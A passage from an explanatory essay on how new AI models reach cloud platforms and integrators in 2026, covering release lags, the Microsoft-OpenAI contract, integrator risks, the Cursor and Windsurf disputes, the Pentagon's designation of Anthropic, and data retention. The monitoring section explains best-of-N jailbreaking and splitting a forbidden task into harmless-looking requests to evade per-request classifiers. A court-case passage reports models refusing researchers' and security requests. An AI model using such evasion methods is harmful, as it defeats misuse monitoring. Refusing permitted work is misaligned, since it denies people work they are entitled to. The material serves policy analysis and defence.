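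The integrator may have to make those choices without the government's findings. The order provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not mention companies that build products on the models. If testers discover that a model is easy to manipulate through hidden text, the integrator may find out only if OpenAI tells it.

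## Why platforms receive the same model at different times

GPT-5.6 went on general sale through OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock on the same day, July 9, after a limited preview. Bedrock's customers had waited more than five weeks for the previous model, GPT-5.5, and Google Cloud sold neither model.

Suppose the company behind the bank clerk's assistant buys all its models through Bedrock. It could open an account with OpenAI on launch day, but it may prefer to wait until Bedrock offers the model. Amazon lets customers count what they spend on OpenAI's models there towards the amount they have already committed to spend on AWS. The models also come with the same access controls, encryption and logs as the rest of Bedrock, which the company's security team may have approved years ago.

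### Release dates in 2026

The lags in this table run from the developer's first release to the model's arrival on the platform:

lag = date on the platform − date on the first-party channel

| Model | First-party release | Platform | Limited preview | General availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | Amazon Bedrock | No date found | June, day not given | 39 to 68 days |
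| GPT-5.6 | July 9 (partial from June 26) | Amazon Bedrock | June 26 | July 9 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 (partial) | Microsoft Foundry | Undated, partial | No date found | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 (partial) | Amazon Bedrock | None found | September 8 | 5 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | From September 3 (partial) | Google Cloud | October 21 | No date found | 48 days to the preview |
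| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Amazon Bedrock | None | June 9 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Google Cloud | None found | November 9 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 (partial) | Google Cloud | None found | October 13 | 13 days |

According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to customers in its Daybreak programme and planned to add a select group before making it broadly available. Many of OpenAI's direct customers therefore got the model after September 3, so their lead over Bedrock's customers was shorter than the five-day lag between the two releases.

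Microsoft announced that Astra would begin rolling out "today" through a Limited Access Program on Foundry and reach more participating customers over the following days. The announcement is undated, so the table gives no lag for Foundry. Some intermediaries were quicker than AWS. Netlify, a web hosting company, offered the model to its customers on September 4, according to its *GPT-6 Astra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* (2026).

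Google Cloud first offered Astra in October as an invitation-only preview. Approved customers could use it for development and internal testing but not in production, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). OpenAI expected general availability within weeks. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no OpenAI model between the preview and November 23, which was 81 days after Astra's first release. The notes also omit the preview itself, so the lack of a later entry is only weak evidence that customers were still waiting.

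Google owns both Gemini and the cloud that sells it, but it still released Gemini 4 Argon in steps. It announced the model on September 30 with restricted access, as 9to5Google reported, and made it generally available on its Agent Platform 13 days later.

### Microsoft's exclusive rights

Until late April, Bedrock could not sell OpenAI's frontier models because Microsoft had exclusive rights to sell them. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). In January 2025 the companies agreed to let OpenAI rent computing power elsewhere, but Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's API.

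OpenAI soon used that freedom. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI would run ChatGPT and its API on Google's cloud in five countries, including the United States and Japan. About 15 months passed before Google could offer OpenAI's frontier models to its own customers. The difficulty of running the models on Google's machines can't explain the whole wait.

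Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their partnership in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's API until OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work, and an independent panel of experts confirmed it. API products that OpenAI developed with other companies also had to run on Azure. OpenAI could offer non-API products to any customer, and API access to US national security customers, on any cloud.

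### The stateful runtime dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that tested the distinction between an API and other products. OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, and that AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks). Amazon invested $15 billion and promised another $35 billion under certain conditions. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the second sum would lapse if the cloud partnership ended, so OpenAI had a strong reason to get its products onto AWS.

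An ordinary model API is stateless, meaning the model keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software must resend any relevant history each time. A stateful environment stores that history, along with the agent's files and other working data. If a bank's agent asked a loan applicant for a missing payslip on Monday, it could resume the application on Thursday without the bank's software reconstructing what had happened.

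On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that Azure remained the exclusive provider of stateless APIs. Any stateless calls that resulted from the work with Amazon "would be hosted on Azure", according to OpenAI (2026). Yet OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes the environment as running natively in Bedrock. The two announcements are consistent if the agent's memory and tools ran on AWS while its requests to the model went to Azure, or if OpenAI did not count those requests as stateless.

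In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). In TechSpot's summary of the dispute, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's rights covered only stateless access and that OpenAI could build other products with third parties as long as they were not primarily APIs. Microsoft replied that nobody could build a working system of this size without relying on stateless calls, and that the plan broke the spirit of the agreement.

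Microsoft had the better technical argument, because whenever a stateful agent takes a step, the environment has to collect the stored history and send it to the model, much as a customer's software does with a stateless API. OpenAI's better argument was that the October terms allowed it to put non-API products on any cloud. A court would have had to decide whether an environment for building agents was such a product, which would have depended on contract wording that outsiders have not seen.

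*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that Microsoft took no legal action. On April 27, the companies changed the contract to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

Microsoft kept one timing advantage. OpenAI (2026) announced that its products would still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the necessary capabilities. Read literally, both conditions must hold before another cloud can go first, though Foley paraphrases the exception as Microsoft being unable or unwilling. The announcement sets no minimum length for Azure's lead. GPT-5.6 became generally available on Bedrock on the same day as on OpenAI's own API, so a lead of a few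 hours, or perhaps a tie, seems to be enough.

### One day later, and the weeks after

AWS opened a limited preview of OpenAI's models on April 28, the day after the contract changed. It also previewed OpenAI's Codex and a service called Bedrock Managed Agents, which was the stateful runtime under a new name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. Engineers could hardly have connected these products to Bedrock in a day, so AWS and OpenAI must have done much of the work while Microsoft still had its exclusive rights.

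The preview offered GPT-5.4. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said GPT-5.5 would follow within weeks, and Amazon dates its arrival only to June. The contract therefore directly explains only the first four days of GPT-5.5's lag, from April 23 to April 27. The rest came after AWS was free to sell the model:

39 − 4 = 35 days at least

68 − 4 = 64 days at most

Uncertainty about the contract may also have slowed preparations, since AWS had little reason to finish a product it might not be allowed to sell. But exclusivity mattered most for earlier models, which Bedrock's customers could not get at all.

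### Chips and capacity

Some of the remaining delay may have come from engineering. Developers tune a model's inference software to particular chips. To move the model to another kind, engineers may have to rewrite the routines that do the heaviest arithmetic and divide the weights differently among the processors. They also have to check that the model's answers haven't become worse, because different chips can round numbers differently.

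OpenAI agreed in February to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, partly for the stateful runtime and Frontier. Many AI models run on graphics processors instead. Amazon did not say which chips served GPT-5.5 on Bedrock, so it is unclear whether moving to Trainium delayed that model.

A developer can do this work before launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Bedrock on the first day, although the model returned to the clouds more slowly after its later suspension. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and Google Cloud says it got the model the same day. Anthropic has a strong incentive to be ready on both platforms. Its filing for a stock market listing shows that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden*.

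Once the software works, the platform still needs enough processors to meet demand. It can admit customers gradually to avoid overloading the service. Microsoft's rollout of Astra over several days fits this explanation, but it also fits caution about the model's cyber capabilities. Microsoft did not give a reason in its announcement.

### Security, regions and missing features

Before a platform sells another company's model, its security staff have to check the service around the model. They need to know who could copy the weights, whether the platform's employees can read prompts, and whether customers' access controls work. Amazon advertises that the hardware it uses for GPT-5.6 gives Amazon's operators no access at the chip level. Any estimate of how much time these checks added to a lag in the table would be a guess.

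A platform can open a preview before all its protections are ready. When Google began previewing OpenAI's models, it still planned to add zero data retention and Confidential Compute, which protects data while it is being processed, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). A bank whose rules required zero retention could test the models on invented loan files, but it would have to wait for that option before using real ones, even if Google lifted the ban on production use first.

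Availability also varies by region. Microsoft offered Astra through worldwide routing or within a US data zone, but not within a European one. Google began selling Gemini 3.8 Flash in September but did not offer processing inside Canada and Japan until November 9. A bank in Tokyo that must keep its data in Japan would have had to wait until then to use the model.

Some features reach different APIs at different times. Gemini 4 Argon can produce answers of up to about a million tokens by continuing in segments. When the model became generally available, customers could use this feature through one of Google's APIs, but it did not reach the Interactions API until 23 days later, on November 5. Google Cloud also releases other companies' models in stages. It offered xAI's Grok 4.7 in preview from September 30 and declared it ready for production on October 27.

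For a particular customer, the date that matters is the latest of several:

T = max(t_platform, t_region, t_features, t_approval)

Here t_platform is the date the model becomes available on the platform, t_region the date it becomes available in the region the customer needs, t_features the date the last essential feature arrives, and t_approval the date the customer's own staff finish their checks. Suppose Bedrock gets a model on day 5, the bank's staff approve it on day 30, and AWS offers it in the required region on day 40. The clerk can't use it before day 40, and that would still be true if Bedrock had got the model on day 1.

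### What a delay does for safety

OpenAI's direct customers were already using GPT-5.5 while Bedrock's customers waited for it. If the model had often misread loan amounts, the direct customers might have found the fault in time for OpenAI to correct it, or at least warn the bank, before any clerk on Bedrock relied on the model. Nobody designed the delay to catch such faults. It came from Microsoft's exclusive rights, which helped its cloud sales and would have ended on April 27 regardless of how safe GPT-5.5 was.

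A late launch on one platform is much less use against deliberate misuse. A fraudster who wanted GPT-5.5 could try to open an account with OpenAI and did not need Bedrock. If the channels have similar rules and safeguards, misuse can begin as soon as the first one opens:

t_misuse = min(t_first-party, t_Bedrock, t_Google Cloud, …)

Delaying the others does not change that date, but it can limit how many people an ordinary fault affects, especially when the customers who receive the model later are banks or hospitals with many clients of their own.

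A delay includes a safety condition if someone can extend it because of what they learn about the model or its users. Microsoft's exclusivity did not include one, since it ended when an agreement was signed, and neither does a wait for new processors or a Japanese data centre. These delays would end on schedule even if early users had found a serious fault, unless someone separately decided to stop the release.

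Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5 meet the test, because a customer needs Anthropic's approval however long it waits. Google similarly restricts a version of Gemini 4 Argon meant for defensive cybersecurity. That version became generally available on the same day as the ordinary one, but only to customers on the allowlist of Google's Fairwind Program. The GPT-5.6 preview also carried a condition, since officials reportedly wanted to know whether the safeguards were adequate.

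The reason Astra reached Bedrock five days late is harder to identify. Constellation Research described Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI released it first to Daybreak customers, whom it had already vetted. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that OpenAI held the model back from Bedrock for safety reasons. Engineering work could equally explain the five days.

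Google Cloud's preview forbade production use, which kept the models' mistakes away from its customers' own clients and so limited harm, whatever Google's motive. But Google set no public safety test for the models to pass before general availability. If a bank's internal testers found that Astra leaked one borrower's details into another's summary, the bank could decide not to use it but would have no clear way to delay the launch for everyone else.

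Under the October 2025 contract, Azure's exclusivity was due to end once the expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI would therefore have gained the right to sell through more clouds just as its models became far more powerful, when there would have been more reason to limit distribution. The panel was to verify the AGI declaration, and Microsoft described no role for it in judging whether wider sales would be safe. The announcement mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" only for Microsoft's own rights to models developed after AGI. The April amendment removed this odd incentive by ending the exclusivity early.

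Accidental delays can make customers less safe too. Microsoft cited OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. If OpenAI is right, a bank that waited for Astra on Google Cloud spent at least seven weeks using a model more likely to do something its staff had not intended. Some employees might also have grown tired of waiting and pasted loan files into their personal ChatGPT accounts, where the bank keeps no logs.

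These accidental delays are likely to shrink. Bedrock's lag fell from more than five weeks for GPT-5.5 to none for GPT-5.6 and at most five days for Astra, and every platform has a commercial reason to be ready on launch day. Customers who used to get models later will then benefit less from other people finding the faults first. A developer and a platform could deliberately preserve some of that benefit, for example by withholding a new model for two weeks from software that handles loans or medical records. During that time, the developer would give the platform a list of the faults found since launch, and the platform could extend the wait if any were serious.

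## Products built on another company's model

When a new model reaches Amazon Bedrock, a bank clerk's AI assistant doesn't change until the company that makes the assistant builds the model into it. That company writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which files and tools it can use, and decides which requests to send it. These choices can make the assistant behave quite differently from the model that its developer and any government testers evaluated.

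### What an integrator adds

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that goes before every request. If it tells the model to summarize each loan file in five lines, the model has little room to explain its doubts, though it may have done so at length in the developer's tests. A clerk reading the summary may then mistake the model's guess about the applicant's income for a fact.

The integrator's software also searches the bank's records and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. If it finds last year's loan agreement instead of this year's, even an excellent model will summarize the wrong document. Memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, can cause a similar mistake. The clerk might tell the assistant in March to ignore small overdrafts and forget the instruction by June, when the bank changes its rule, so the assistant might keep ignoring them.

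Tools let a model act, for example by sending an email or updating a record. A model with tools might send the customer a wrong answer before the clerk has a chance to notice it, whereas without tools the answer would appear on her screen first.

Many integrators also route requests among several models, sending easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. A bank that tries the assistant on a hundred difficult files may mostly be testing the expensive model. If the router sends most everyday files to the cheap model, the bank will learn little from the trial about how well the assistant handles them.

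An integrator can retrain a model whose weights are public. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Retraining can weaken the refusals the original developer trained into the model, and extensive retraining can give the integrator legal duties of its own.

The developer can also change the product by retiring the model it runs on. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from December 1, 2026. An integrator's software would keep working, but its answers, speed and costs would change. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini for shutdown on December 11 without rerouting requests, so software that still called them would get an error. Fine-tuned versions would stop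 working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

OpenAI had given six months' notice, a reasonable time for testing. But according to TecAdmin's price comparison, an integrator moving from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, would pay $1 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens and $5 instead of $2 per million output tokens. An integrator that summarizes thousands of loan files a day might choose the cheaper GPT-6 Luna instead. The clerk would then be relying on a model her bank had never tried, though the product's name and buttons would be unchanged.

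### Cascading effects

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that safety tests miss much of what happens between the model and the user. Tests of a model generally leave out what integrators add to it. Tests of a finished product include the additions but treat the product as a black box, so they may detect a fault without revealing its cause. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to describe how each part's effects feed into the next and build up.

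The parts of a product built around another company's model can make five kinds of changes. They can add information or abilities, alter how the model processes a request, bring in details about the user, restrict what goes in or comes out, or change how the answer is presented. Presentation can also affect the answer's content. If a clerk's summary form has a box for "risk rating", the model will probably fill it in, even if the file contains little evidence.

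The paper's main example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. When an employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, the system retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, although he has only had a bad day. The company's server then sends a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the company is left with a formal report about his mental health.

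The model that wrote the reply could have passed every safety test, because the mistake happened before it received any input. The outside service may also have a good record on single messages. It probably went wrong here because the retrieved messages made an ordinary complaint look like part of a pattern.

Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such faults are hard to trace. Each company sees only the parts it manages. The parts can influence one another through loops and repeated calls, so a fault may come from a combination of parts rather than any single one. The route through the parts can also change with each request, especially when an AI agent chooses its own tools. Publishing a model's weights helps only a little, because the software around the model can remain hidden.

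The paper is conceptual. The chatbot is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often cascades cause harm or how large the effects are. They also overstate the case in places. Early on they accept that auditors can sometimes separate the parts of a supply chain, but later claim that all supply chains have interactions that are hard to capture with current audits.

An integrator could measure the effect in its own product. Let *e* be the share of summaries that misstate the loan amount. The interaction between document search and memory is

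interaction = e(both) − e(search only) − e(memory only) + e(neither)

Suppose the error rate is 1% with neither feature, 2% with either one alone and 10% with both. Separate tests would lead the integrator to expect about 3% with both, and the interaction is

10 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 7 percentage points.

If the result were close to zero, testing the features separately would be enough. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, because five on-off features give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the product. The integrator could start with the versions most customers use. But it can't switch off the developer's classifiers to see what they contribute, so it needs the developer's help with that part.

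Neumann and Singh present their audits as an addition to tests of the model itself, which remain necessary. Their argument is strongest for ordinary products, where harm depends on which records the software retrieves and what it does with the model's answer.

### When the integrator releases the model

An integrator can stage its own release of another company's model, as Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub did with its coding assistant, Copilot. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GitHub began offering it in Copilot the same day, but as a public preview with a gradual rollout. On Copilot's business plans, an administrator also had to switch on a policy for GPT-5 before the company's programmers could choose it.

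A programmer could therefore read about GPT-5 and still not have it weeks later, because the rollout had not reached her account or because nobody had changed the setting. If new models are off by default, a busy administrator can delay one indefinitely by doing nothing, but if they are on by default, staff may be using a model before the company's security team has heard of it.

A setting that lets an administrator accept or refuse a new model could work as a safety check, since she can wait for reports of faults and refuse the model if the faults are serious. In practice, she may have little information besides the developer's announcement and complaints from programmers who want the new model. The setting would be more useful if the integrator showed its own test results beside it.

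Apple's customers do not choose a model at all. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would use people's personal information and act inside their apps, but in March 2025 it postponed the release. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and that the more personal Siri would arrive that year.

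Google had been selling Gemini models to other customers throughout the delay. iPhone owners had to wait for Apple's release, which depended on whether Siri could safely read their messages and operate their apps. Apple also said its AI features would continue to run on its own devices and private cloud. iPhone owners can learn very little from Google's launch dates about when they will get a model or how it will behave.

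### Conditions passed down by contract

The developer usually has no contract with the clerk, so it has to rely on other companies to pass its rules on to her. The developer's usage policy binds the integrator, which writes matching rules into its contract with the bank. The bank then includes them in its instructions to staff.

Some uses, such as fraud or building weapons, are banned, and others are allowed only under certain conditions. Under Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, a company that uses Claude for consumer-facing decisions about loans must have a qualified person review the output and must disclose that AI was involved. This rule probably wouldn't cover the clerk's internal summary, because a bank employee reads it. Both conditions would apply if the bank put the same assistant on its website to tell applicants whether they qualify.

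Developers' business terms also tend to forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train competing models. This is awkward for a company such as Cursor, which sells access to other companies' models while building its own. Its engineers have to keep the two kinds of work separate, and a supplier can't easily check that they do.

The integrator is normally responsible for its own users. If one customer used the integrator's product to write fraudulent letters, the model's developer could suspend the integrator's account, and every other customer would lose access to the model too. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting integrators attach a scrambled identifier for each user to their requests. If the integrator sends reliable identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user without knowing who that person is.

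Large integrators often negotiate their own terms. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners to ensure that they follow its terms and that the integration is safe at scale. These contracts are private, so outsiders tend to learn about a clause only when one side invokes it.

### Windsurf

In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a coding tool that offered Claude and other models, for about $3 billion. Anthropic launched Claude 4 on May 22 without giving Windsurf direct access to it. On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had also decided to cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models, with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for that capacity.

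Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was expected to buy Windsurf, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. The shortage may have been real, but the expected sale best explains why Anthropic singled out Windsurf.

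Windsurf let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and bought some Claude capacity from other companies that ran the model, though not enough to replace what it had lost. Such intermediaries can therefore reduce the effect of a developer's decision to cut off an integrator, as long as they have spare processors and their contracts allow the sale.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. The AI company Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and the tool soon had full access to Claude again. Users had lost and regained that access because of negotiations over who would own Windsurf.

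### Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. It already owned xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the last day.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited two precedents from companies now part of SpaceX: Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra. It said it would not supply future models to Cursor.

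The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not publish the clause, but the dates suggest a period of 90 days:

August 14 + 90 days = November 12

Cursor's users therefore had 76 days' notice, compared with less than five for Windsurf. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Musk said he "couldn't care less", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*.

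OpenAI's worry about distillation was reasonable given Musk's admission, though OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking the terms. OpenAI also had a commercial interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that OpenAI recommended its own coding product, Codex, as one way for Cursor's users to keep using OpenAI's models. Users could also connect a personal OpenAI account to Cursor, which would work for chat and some agent tasks but not for autocomplete or background agents. This option fits poorly with a fear that SpaceX would collect the models' answers, because they would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned. But OpenAI could have monitored each user's account separately and closed it if necessary.

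Cutting off Cursor's access to GPT would probably have put little pressure on SpaceX. The Next Web (2026) reported that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had already released Grok 4.5 together in July, so Cursor had a capable model of its own. The cutoff would mainly have hurt the programmers who preferred GPT.

Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. It promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though SpaceX was also its competitor. Anthropic may have wanted to stay on good terms with SpaceX because it reportedly pays the company $1.25 billion a month to use data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

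On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models instead of cutting it off, but gave no new end date, Clubic reports. SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build at the end of November. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added the GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies' teams.

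The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI did not explain the protections in detail. They might include limits on storing outputs or a right to inspect SpaceX's training data, either of which would resolve the original objection. TechCrunch raised the unconfirmed possibility that OpenAI also wanted the revenue before its planned stock market listing.

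Cursor's subscribers apparently waited about three months longer for Astra than OpenAI's first customers did, even though OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. A bank that buys an assistant should probably ask the integrator which of its supply contracts would end if someone bought it, and whether it has tested a replacement model.

### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk" label

Customers can object to a developer's conditions too. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. They then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

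Talks collapsed in early 2026. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided under two laws that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred its products from the department's contracts. Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts, which reached opposite results. The table draws on accounts by law firms, including Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

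| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld by two votes to one |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
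| Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No; the cause was its refusal of a contract term |

The appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and partly on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Department of War feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court considered this fear reasonable.

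According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning is sound for hosted models in general, because a customer can run Claude on its own secure servers, where Anthropic cannot access it, and still get the refusals that Anthropic trained into it.

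It is harder to see why those refusals warrant banning a supplier. If they do, GPT-5.6 Sol could also be a supply chain risk, since it refused most of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's own tests. A commander needs to know whether a tool will work, but the usual remedy is to buy a different one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

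The court also accepted that the department had no less restrictive option. Yet the department gave itself until September 30, almost seven months, to end its work with Anthropic, and it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting summarized in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This suggests that the department could have managed the risk for some months while it looked for another supplier, though it doesn't prove the fear was insincere, because replacing software in military systems takes time.

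On October 13 Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

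Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed that figure, and the company still completed one of the largest stock market listings in history in November.

The label also affects companies that had no part in the dispute. The department has asked some contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude or sign such a certificate until a contracting officer gives it a specific written instruction. But the National Law Review advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. An aircraft parts maker that has never bought anything from Anthropic might still use a word processor whose assistant sends some requests to Claude. To sign the certificate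 honestly, the company would need its integrator to disclose which models the assistant uses, and perhaps to switch Claude off.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft carry Claude and sell cloud services to the Defense Department, so they have a similar problem on a larger scale. They continued to offer Claude. AWS put Fable 5 on general sale in June, three months after the label, and Google Cloud added Fable 5.2 in November. A cloud platform can keep Claude out of its defence work and still sell it to banks, because each customer has a separate account and chooses its own models. An integrator whose product routes every customer's requests among the same few models would first have to build that separation.

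## Monitoring misuse when the cloud holds the data

Cloud platforms keep each customer's account separate. Many businesses buy models through these platforms so that their requests won't be stored or shown to the model's developer. This privacy also makes some misuse harder to detect, because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless.

### Attacks spread over many requests

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and waits for one to work. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others. After 500 tries, the chance of at least one success is

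1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that refuses one wording tends to refuse similar ones, so an attacker may need more tries than this. But a classifier that checks one request at a time cannot detect that a request follows 499 others.

An attacker can also split a task into innocent-looking parts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator might routinely ask either question.

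A provider could catch much best-of-N jailbreaking by counting refusals, without storing any text. If the attacker sends all 500 versions, all but two or three will probably fail, and a bank clerk's assistant should almost never produce hundreds of refusals. Counting refusals helps little against a split task, because the model may answer every question. The case for keeping the text of requests is therefore much stronger for split tasks and long campaigns, such as espionage, than for best-of-N.

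### The rules for Covered Models

Before June 2026, Bedrock's design kept model developers from accessing customers' data. AWS copies each developer's model and software into accounts that the Bedrock team operates and the developer cannot enter, according to an answer to the question *Amazon Bedrock* on AWS's help forum. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that this guarantee helped Bedrock pass legal and security reviews at the companies that bought it.

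Anthropic changed the terms on June 9, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as its first Covered Models, its label for models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. On every platform that offers a Covered Model, the company holding the prompts and answers must keep them for 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

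By default, customers who had zero data retention lost it for these models. Under Anthropic's service terms, its right to retain and review this data overrides any earlier promise not to store it. Older Claude models kept their existing terms, and individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A business that buys directly from Anthropic can turn on retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

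Software checks the stored data for signs of misuse. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after the software flags it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and see records of access.

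These limits protect well against a curious employee but less well against a court order or a serious break-in, since 30 days of loan files now exist for someone to demand or steal. Zero retention would have left no stored copy.

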